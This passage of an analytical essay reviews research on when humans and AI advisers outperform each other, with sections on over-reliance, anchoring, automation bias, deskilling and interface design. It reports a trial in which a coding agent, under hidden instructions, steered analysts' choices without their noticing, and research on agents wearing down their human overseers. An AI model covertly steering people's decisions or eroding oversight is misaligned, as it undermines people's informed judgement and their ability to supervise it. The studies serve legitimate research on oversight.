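| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 649 of 1,025 (63%) | 75 of 485 (15%) |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 350 of 534 (66%) | 61 of 397 (15%) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 345 of 519 (66%) | 141 of 635 (22%) |
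| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 9 of 47 (19%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Colorectal videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 251 of 1,078 (23%) | 540 of 1,494 (36%) |

The AI was more accurate than the people in all four failures. Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm gradually makes people less willing to correct it. They warn that users who rely too much on such an algorithm lose the chance to contribute.

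Over-reliance does not explain these failures, because people very rarely gave up a right answer for wrong advice. They kept a wrong answer against right advice about 6 times as often as they gave up a right one in the small-bowel study, and about 11 times as often in the knee study, with the other two failures in between. Part of this is because a stronger AI offers more right advice to reject, but the percentages in the table account for the number of opportunities and show the same pattern. These doctors relied on the AI too little. The radiologists in the knee study would have beaten the AI if they had accepted its advice on 47 more of the 238 wrong answers they kept, provided they gave up no more right ones.

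The paper also describes the trap more narrowly, as a failure to identify the cases where the AI errs. That description fits the data, because in each failure more of the doctors' overrides were wrong than right. The difference between the two descriptions matters when choosing a remedy. Campagner and colleagues recommend protocols that slow people down, such as making them commit to a judgement before they see the advice. This makes sense for people who accept advice too easily, but these doctors already made their own judgement first and accepted the advice too rarely.

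In an experiment with 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI model read chest X-rays better than most of the participants, yet showing them its output did not improve their readings on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment, attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the doctors gave the output too little weight.

### What asking for the human judgement first may have done

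In most of the seven studies, people recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice straight afterwards and then gave a final answer. People who have just committed to a diagnosis have a reason to defend it. The colorectal study was the exception. Its endoscopists had given their unaided answers at least two weeks earlier and were looking at each video afresh. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they kept their answer only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 59 to 84 per cent in the four failures. They also gave up right answers more often than participants in any other study, as one would expect of people less attached to their earlier answers.

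The original knee and heart-trace experiments provide more direct evidence. They also tested showing the AI's advice before asking for the human judgement. This order was associated with higher accuracy than the reverse order, and higher than either the person or the AI achieved alone. So a person and an AI may be able to succeed together at the same kinds of task in which they failed.

The spinal X-ray study counts against this explanation. People in that study gave their own diagnosis first and still rejected correct advice only 19 per cent of the time. The evidence is weak because it includes only 47 relevant cases, and the paper's description of seven orthopaedists and 12 images does not match the 288 judgements in its table.

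The eight patterns require a first judgement, made before people see the advice, and collecting it may cause the stubbornness that then appears in the patterns. An office could avoid this by collecting unaided judgements weeks earlier, as Reverberi and colleagues did, or from different staff, but it would then be somewhat less certain about what the advice changed.

Doctors in the ulcerative colitis study rejected correct advice at the same rate as those in the small-bowel study, yet doctor and AI together did better than either alone. The difference is that these doctors were more accurate than the AI to begin with. When people mostly keep their first answers, the pair's accuracy stays close to their own, so a small gain puts the pair ahead of both members only if the person started out ahead of the algorithm. Even this success is a little doubtful. The pair got 70 more cases right than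 the doctors alone, but a net 37 of those came from cases in which the doctor had agreed with the AI and then changed the answer. It is hard to see how the advice could have caused that gain.

### Information that only the person has

The simplest reason a person and an algorithm can do better together is that each has information the other lacks. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954, a formula predicts from a professor's past habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema that night. An observer who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the formula. The letter from Marta's employer gave Ruth the same kind of information, since the model had no field for late payroll reports.

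Meehl worried that people would see "broken legs", or exceptions to the algorithm's prediction, where there were none. The upper inequality expresses this worry in numbers, since it holds only if people find real exceptions more often than they invent them. In the knee study, the radiologists identified 202 real exceptions and 238 false ones.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such a gap in information. They recruited 664 people to predict the sale prices of houses from eight facts about each, with a model's prediction beside them. The model was not given three of the eight: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price each time, and then predicted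 12 more without feedback. On average, their predictions were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's.

The researchers also told some participants which facts the model lacked, either once at the start or beside every house. The repeated reminders changed how people combined the information but did not make them significantly more accurate. The single notice increased errors among people with less experience of house prices. People seem to have worked out from the feedback which facts were useful, whether or not they were told what the model was missing.

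The experiment had no group that worked without the model. It therefore shows that people with a model beat the model alone, but not that they beat people alone, which complementarity also requires. The setting was also easy, because the facts were few and neatly tabulated, and an engineer could have added the missing columns to the model's input. At a child-abuse hotline, by contrast, the worker hears the caller's voice, while the model uses only administrative records. Holstein and colleagues cite field research in which hotline workers used what they heard to avoid some of the model's errors, particularly its failures to flag a case. In interviews, however, the workers said they were unsure what information the model used. Ruth is in the same position. If she assumes the score already reflects the employer's letter, she has no reason to let the letter outweigh the score.

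### Different errors, and knowing whose they are

A person and an algorithm with the same information can still complement each other if they make mistakes on different cases. The cases where both start out wrong roughly limit their joint accuracy, because neither can correct the other. In the knee study, this happened in only 83 of 1,548 judgements (5.4 per cent), so someone who always sided with whichever was right would have scored 95 per cent. If their errors had been unrelated, multiplying the two error rates (0.237 × 0.198) suggests that both would have been wrong in 4.7 per cent of cases.

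The colorectal pair had less opportunity to correct each other's errors. Both parties were wrong at first in 13 per cent of cases, about twice as many as unrelated errors would produce, so choosing between their answers could give at most 87 per cent accuracy. Yet this pair succeeded and the knee pair failed. Campagner and colleagues put great weight on errors being "de-correlated", and recommend that designers build algorithms with a distinct perspective on the problem. The comparison suggests that different errors help only if someone can tell which party is right.

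The endoscopists could judge, to a useful degree, when their own diagnoses and the AI's were likely to be right. Reverberi and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in each diagnosis and how confident the AI seemed. Their unaided diagnoses were right 64 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence very low and 85 per cent when they rated it very high. The AI's diagnoses were right 67 per cent of the time when they rated its confidence very low and 91 per cent when they rated it very high. They also acted on these impressions. When they had disagreed with the AI, they adopted its diagnosis in 28 per cent of cases if they rated its confidence very low and 89 per cent if they rated it very high.

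The tool gave no reasons for its diagnoses. Endoscopists judged its confidence by whether the on-screen label stayed steady or kept changing and dropping out. Ruth cannot judge confidence this way, because her red band looks the same for a score of 71 as for 99.

Software can also decide which cases to leave to people. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested an AI that read chest X-rays first and passed the uncertain ones to physicians. This combination scored 0.869, compared with 0.847 for the AI alone and 0.808 for physicians alone, though the margins of error overlap.

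### What the syntheses of experiments found

Seven studies of medical images are a narrow base for a general answer. The best-known attempt at one is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that studies of different tasks, such as diagnosing patients and estimating house prices, can be compared on one scale.

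The pairs did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever party was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were in decisions, where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). In creative tasks, such as producing a text or a picture, the pairs did better on average than the better party alone (0.19). That gain could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

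The pattern in the clinical table also appears here on a larger scale. The pair beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI (0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). One of the pooled papers used the same screen and the same AI accuracy (73 per cent) for different tasks. People alone scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the pair scored 69. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the pair scored 90.

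Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and they tend to stay close to their first impressions. That would explain much of the clinical table, but it does not fit the hotel review task, where people moved most of the way towards the AI, or the bird task, where the gain was nine points.

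The average is not very stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall effect in either direction when counting only the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also used an older kind of AI than the programs that now write text and code.

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature, choose the papers and extract the numbers, and the agents will continue to do this as new studies appear. The first results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. More capable AI has therefore not made complementarity the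 normal result, at least in the experiments run so far.

The comparison with the better party uses only 54 experiments, because few studies measured the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work themselves, on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate bodies of evidence support much the same conclusion.

The new analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis had suggested this, but only three of its experiments had a fixed division of subtasks. The new finding is exploratory, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways too. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that people do best at subtasks that require understanding context or emotion, and AI at repetitive, high-volume ones.

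### Whether people had a chance to learn

A poor average may also reflect how the experiments were designed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants mostly could not have learned when to trust the AI. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which participants found out the right answers.

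Results with such feedback averaged 0.12 and those without it −0.17, although neither was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice, where *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check over time whether they accompany correct answers.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. If the reading is correct, Ruth's office is at a disadvantage, because she usually hears how a decision turned out only when somebody appeals or the money goes missing. She would need to see a fair sample of outcomes, including files she handled correctly, to learn much about the model or her own judgment.

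### Is complementarity the right thing to want?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity is a poor measure of success when used alone, for four reasons. It lacks a theory of how the person's and the algorithm's contributions turn into a joint decision. One can establish it only after the right answers are known, so it can't help a caseworker decide a current case. It is purely relative, so a caseworker and a model that both perform very badly can achieve it by doing slightly better together. And it ignores the size of the gain and what it took to achieve it.

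The complaint about relative accuracy seems to me the most serious of these for a public office. An average can improve while some group of applicants does worse, and accuracy was only one of the reasons for keeping a person in the process.

The time Ruth spends matters too. If she had to spend an hour on every file to gain one percentage point, the families at the back of the queue would wait longer.

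Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping the idea of complementarity but treating a record of it as evidence that a particular way of working is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate answers to the kind of question it handles. On this view, a patient or a benefits applicant has reason to accept a decision if a reliable process produced it. Signs of reliability include past complementarity, testing under realistic conditions, trained staff, and consistent accuracy across different groups of people.

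Complementarity is then neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always follows an algorithm that is never wrong is part of a perfectly reliable process, even though the pair can't beat the algorithm. And if the person and the algorithm are both bad judges, the pair can beat each of them and still be too inaccurate to rely on. The reply answers the complaint about relative accuracy fairly well, because it no longer judges reliability by a single number. It helps an office less when the signs of reliability conflict, for instance when the pair is more accurate on average but takes twice as long, because Ferrario and colleagues let the weight of each sign depend on the setting.

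## How over-reliance arises and how large it is

In the four clinical studies where doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone, rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice. But over-reliance still leads people to abandon correct judgements, and it has several causes that can act on the same person at once. Ruth may pass over the employer's letter because she has stopped looking closely, because the score has raised her own estimate, because she doesn't have time to read it, or because she thinks the model knows better. A remedy for one cause may not address the others.

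### Reduced vigilance

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) traces the recognition of over-reliance to the aviation industry of the late 1980s. Early explanations centred on complacency, a contented state in which someone monitoring a reliable machine stops watching it closely. To work out how much watching was enough, researchers borrowed a theorem from signal processing, under which tracking a quantity that rises and falls requires at least two samples per cycle. If a gauge's needle can swing out and back in ten seconds, for example, the operator has to look at it at least every five. By this standard, complacency depends on how often the operator looks, regardless of whether they miss a fault.

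Mosier and colleagues coined the term "automation bias" while studying accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on flight-management systems. On their account, pilots use the machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of searching for information and weighing it.

The resulting errors can be omissions or commissions, a distinction that Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, take from the same line of research. Ruth makes an error of omission if she pays a bad claim because no red band appeared, and an error of commission if she holds up a good claim because one did. Reduced vigilance naturally leads to omissions, but experiments that show people advice on every case mostly record commissions, so they probably miss much of the harm that worried the aviation researchers.

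### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward the first number they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and it happens even without a computer. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet they anchored on the listed price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own professional judgement.

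Rosbach and colleagues measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

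Research on advice often treats a person's final estimate as a weighted average:

*F* = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *A*

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *w* is the weight the person gives the advice. If a pathologist alone estimated 20 per cent, the AI's estimate was 40 per cent and the pathologist's final answer was 30 per cent, *w* is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues estimated the two weights separately and found 0.55 for the pathologists' own earlier estimates and 0.44 for the AI's.

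A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable, because it is sensible to average one's own view with that of an equally good, independent adviser. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, which is arguably too little. However, the pathologists still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, which is worrying. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

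### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as an error if it fell on the wrong side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum needed for one way of sequencing a tumour's DNA. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above this threshold, the laboratory may miss a mutation. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (7 per cent), an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side moved to the wrong side after incorrect advice. In 29 judgements, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one after correct advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the 7 per cent from this experiment, so the two papers provide only one piece of evidence.

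With the AI's help, estimates were nevertheless closer to the truth on average, missing by about 12 percentage points instead of 14. The two results are compatible. If the true figure is 26, moving an estimate from 27 to 24 adds one point of error but puts the sample on the wrong side of the line. An office that judged its software by average error alone would overlook such mistakes.

The 7 per cent is a share of all the pathologists' judgements, including the many in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to accept. As a share of the judgements in which they could have made this mistake, the figure must be higher. Among the radiologists who read knee scans, the same mistake made up 1.4 per cent of all judgements but 9 per cent of those in which it was possible.

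But the design also tends to inflate the figure because, as in the colorectal study, no group judged the images twice without the AI. Some of the 38 would probably have crossed the line anyway.

Earlier reviews fall in a similar range. Rosbach and colleagues cite one that found rates of 6 to 11 per cent across several medical fields, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent. This increase is relative, so a doctor who would be wrong on 20 cases in 100 without advice would be wrong on about 25 with wrong advice.

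### Time pressure

The pathologists made half of their judgements in each round under a ten-second countdown. The countdown did not make them switch to a wrong answer more often, since 19 of the 38 overturned judgements came with it and 19 without. It does seem to have made those errors larger, as the estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. With only 19 cases in each condition, Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference statistically.

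They did test how far people moved towards the AI's advice across all the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

Other experiments on time pressure had different results. In at least one, people relied on automation less when they were rushed, possibly because advice also takes time to read. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure in a clinic or a benefits office, which comes from the number of cases still waiting. Ruth, for example, can spend twenty minutes on Marta's file if she takes ten from somebody else's.

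### The cost of checking

A person may accept advice without checking it because checking costs more than it seems to be worth. In simple terms, a check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal it, *H* is the harm a wrong decision does and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose the model's advice is wrong on 10 files in 100, a check catches 60 per cent of those errors, each wrong decision does €400 worth of harm and ten minutes of Ruth's time costs €8. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.60 × €400, or €24 a file, so she should check. If a better model is wrong on only 3 files in 100, the benefit falls to €7.20, and checking every file no longer pays.

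Improving a model can make checking it no longer worth the effort, and then nobody catches the errors that remain. A caseworker who stops checking for this reason isn't biased, because each check has become less likely to find an error. The office can respond by making checks easier or by reserving them for files where errors are more likely.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose interests are considered. Checking takes Ruth's time, which matters more to her if her manager counts the files she closes each day, but Marta is the one harmed if an error is missed. A caseworker who considers only her own workload will check too little, even when more checking would benefit the office as a whole. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly approved notices under targets that rewarded volume.

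Early research mostly attributed automation bias to multitasking. But people with only one task also showed the bias, and researchers cited by Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of verifying the machine's output may be a separate cause. If so, two equally accurate advisers could produce different amounts of over-reliance if one's answers take a minute to verify and the other's take an hour.

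### Belief in the machine's competence

People may also follow a machine because they think it is better at the task than they are. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, separated this belief from anchoring. They gave more than 1,300 teachers in Greece identical student work with an incorrect grade already attached. They randomly varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Teachers could anchor on the grade under either label, so any difference between the two groups had to come from the label.

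The study measured the gap between the teacher's corrected grade and the objective one. When the original grade was too harsh, this gap was 22 per cent larger if the grade was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh grade an average of 2 marks from the objective one, they would leave an AI's harsh grade 2.44 marks away. When the original grade was too lenient, the researchers detected no difference between the two labels.

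Teachers who saw a harsh grade labeled as coming from an AI credited the algorithm with more ability and more responsibility for the result, and Goulas and colleagues calculate that these beliefs explain over half of the effect. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself because the experiment randomized the labels but not the beliefs. Every grade was wrong, so the experiment could not test whether the AI label would have helped teachers accept correct grades.

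If the pattern holds outside schools, staff would be slower to undo a harsh error, such as a false flag on the file of someone like Marta, when they think an AI made it.

A reader can also overrate a machine by misunderstanding what its accuracy means. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that much over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is in the first place. Bayes' rule, which takes the base rate into account, gives the chance that a flagged file in Ruth's office is bad:

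(0.80 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.244 × 0.90) ≈ 0.27

The 0.80 is the share of bad files that the model catches, the 0.10 is the share of all files that are bad, and the 0.244 is the share of good files that the model flags by mistake. If Ruth knows only that the model "catches 80 per cent of errors", she may take a red band to mean an 80 per cent chance of an error, three times the true figure. The proposal explains how a careful, unhurried person could over-rely on the model. Mikhaylova and colleagues had not yet tested it on people using decision support.

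In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people online a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points, which is over-reliance in the strict sense because the advice was plainly wrong. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

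The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale. A belief that machines are neutral therefore can't fully explain the influence. A chatbot also gives arguments, and people may have found those convincing regardless of who ran the chatbot.

### Whether expertise protects people

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The study sorted them into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance was 0.06 lower, on a 0-to-1 scale, with each step up. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Higher confidence in the final, AI-aided estimate was associated with more reliance, but perhaps only because agreeing with the AI made people surer.

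Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that younger Greek teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge harsh AI grades. This need not conflict with the result for pathologists. A pathologist can check the AI's number against years of looking at tissue, but being good with computers doesn't help a teacher judge what grade an essay deserves.

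Bad advice can do more damage to the decisions of skilled people, because they are usually right without it. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool.

### Advice that people rework

All of these measures assume that a person either follows advice or doesn't. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that many doctors did something in between. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. Using records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that an AI's recommendations were better overall than the treatments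 doctors had chosen, but not in complex cases.

They then gave each of 228 American critical-care physicians written descriptions of up to six complex cases. A panel of five sepsis specialists had already rated every possible treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without the AI.

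| Kind of advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without any AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

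Physicians in this group over-relied on the AI too. With its advice, 26.8 per cent picked exactly the treatment it named, compared with 8.0 per cent of unaided physicians, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, physicians also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid or a lower dose of a drug. Those neighbouring treatments were much more often the best choice than treatments further off. The recommendation had improved the decision even though the physician rejected it, which is the indirect influence in the paper's title.

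Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. One participant wrote of feeling "like someone else was watching over me", but only seven participants said the AI had made them think harder, so the evidence for that explanation is weak. Anchoring could produce the same pattern, because a person who adjusts from a number that is wrong but close may end up closer to the right answer than one who starts with no number.

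The AI's list of options to avoid influenced physicians in a clearly harmful way. When the list included a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

### When both answers are defensible

The term over-reliance applies only where there is a right answer, and many professional decisions don't have one. Ruth's office could average Marta's irregular wages over three months or twelve, and a reasonable official could defend either. If software suggests three months and every caseworker agrees, that suggestion becomes the office's policy, even though nobody has made an error.

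AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, present people with many such choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, whose board wanted to know whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it.

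*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts faced. They had to measure productivity as either crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating cost. They could adjust statistically for differences between farms, or compare how enrolled and other farms had changed over time. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and they could weight all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, and each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points.

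For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue honestly for that option. If the agent had had no influence, analysts would have chosen its option half the time. On the four analytical choices, they chose it 86 per cent of the time.

A strong argument can rightly persuade an analyst who has no view, and many of the analysts probably had none. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position on 77 per cent of the choices. On 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who did hold a view switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued against them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

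The coin flip had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 percentage points, which could be chance. The agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer.

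More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. This omission is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may look, because an analyst explaining a method to a board normally gives the reason for it, not who suggested it, and a borrowed reason can still be a good one. Still, a reader of those justifications could not have told how much the agent had shaped the work. The estate agents' denials suggest that asking professionals directly wouldn't settle that question either.

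The analysts who used the agent also produced sounder work by ordinary standards. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6 per cent of their analyses and in 55 per cent of those done without AI, and their median time was 65 minutes instead of 90, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). However, the comparison group was not randomly assigned. It consisted of the 11 analysts, out of 61 recruited, who chose not to use the agent, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The 55 per cent therefore represents only about six people, and the 11 may have differed from the other 50 in skill or habits as well as in their use of AI.

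The trial had other limits. It used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had no more than two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. The agent was also instructed to take a side, which an ordinary agent is not.

That last limit matters less than it first appears to. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without such instructions, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. An ordinary agent thus also favours certain options, and they are the same ones for everyone. If forty analysts follow the same agent, their agreement may look like independent confirmation when it all comes from one source.

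### Loss of skill through disuse

A person who stops doing a task may also become worse at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the practice operators need, but still requires them to step in when something unusual goes wrong. In a passage that *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes, she described the automated systems of her day as "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once controlled the process by hand. She warned that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

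The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI polyp-detection tool at the end of 2021, for some examinations but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points.

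The study compared two periods rather than comparing doctors who had used AI with similar doctors who hadn't, so a change in the patients, the workload or other conditions at those centres could account for part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less vigilant, having grown used to the tool pointing things out, and looked less carefully when it was switched off. The difference matters because doctors can start paying attention again much sooner than they can relearn how to see a flat polyp. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test them all without it.

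### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because its makers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance and a check of the finished output will miss some errors. The overseer has to follow the agent's plan, tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them, and approve one step after another. People then stop reading what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose practice and their sense of what is going on. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that companies train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could also shape the next model.

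The claim about attention is better supported. In research that the paper cites, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also described the work as stultifying. These accounts of how people behave while an agent is running fit what the aviation researchers found about people who monitor reliable machines.

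Mitchell and colleagues' claim that agents reduce people's abilities goes further than this evidence. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and much of what it cites on lost skills concerns older automation, chatbots or people's own reports. One of its sources found reduced connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, but it does not show that anyone became worse at catching errors. A direct test would measure the same overseers' abilities without the agent, before and after months of using it.

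Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that beginners never acquire the skills. A before-and-after study like the Polish one would miss this, because trainees have no earlier performance to compare against. An office that hires caseworkers after installing a model might see no decline in anyone's judgement, yet ten years later have nobody who can assess a file without the model's score.

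## Interface designs meant to reduce over-reliance

An office whose caseworkers accept too much bad advice can change what they see on the screen or when they see it. The effects of such changes are easy to misjudge, because people who accept fewer wrong recommendations after a redesign may have become better at spotting them or may be rejecting more advice of every kind.

### Better judgement or less acceptance

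Suppose a model recommends "pay" or "investigate" on 100 files and is right on 80. A caseworker either accepts each recommendation or does the opposite. The invented counts below compare her results using the present screen with three possible results of a redesign.

| Result | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present screen | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
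| Better judgement | 64 (80%) | 6 (30%) | 78 |
| Less acceptance | 40 (50%) | 6 (30%) | 54 |
| More acceptance | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 81 |

Better judgement and less acceptance both halve over-reliance, but better judgement adds 6 right decisions, while less acceptance loses 18. Counting right decisions alone can also mislead. The caseworker gets the highest total when she accepts more of everything, because the model is right more often than she is, but she then catches fewer of its errors than before. The gap between her acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice is more informative. It is 20 percentage points on the present screen, 50 with better judgement, and 20 in the other two rows.

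Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate the amount of advice people follow from their skill in choosing which advice to follow. If a caseworker follows a share *a* of the advice with no idea which of it is right, and the model is right with probability *q*, her expected accuracy is

*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.8, raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases her accuracy from 56 to 74 per cent without any gain in skill. Studies that measure both sides have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted 7 in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, 5 in which it did harm and 6 with no explicit effect.

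### Explanations

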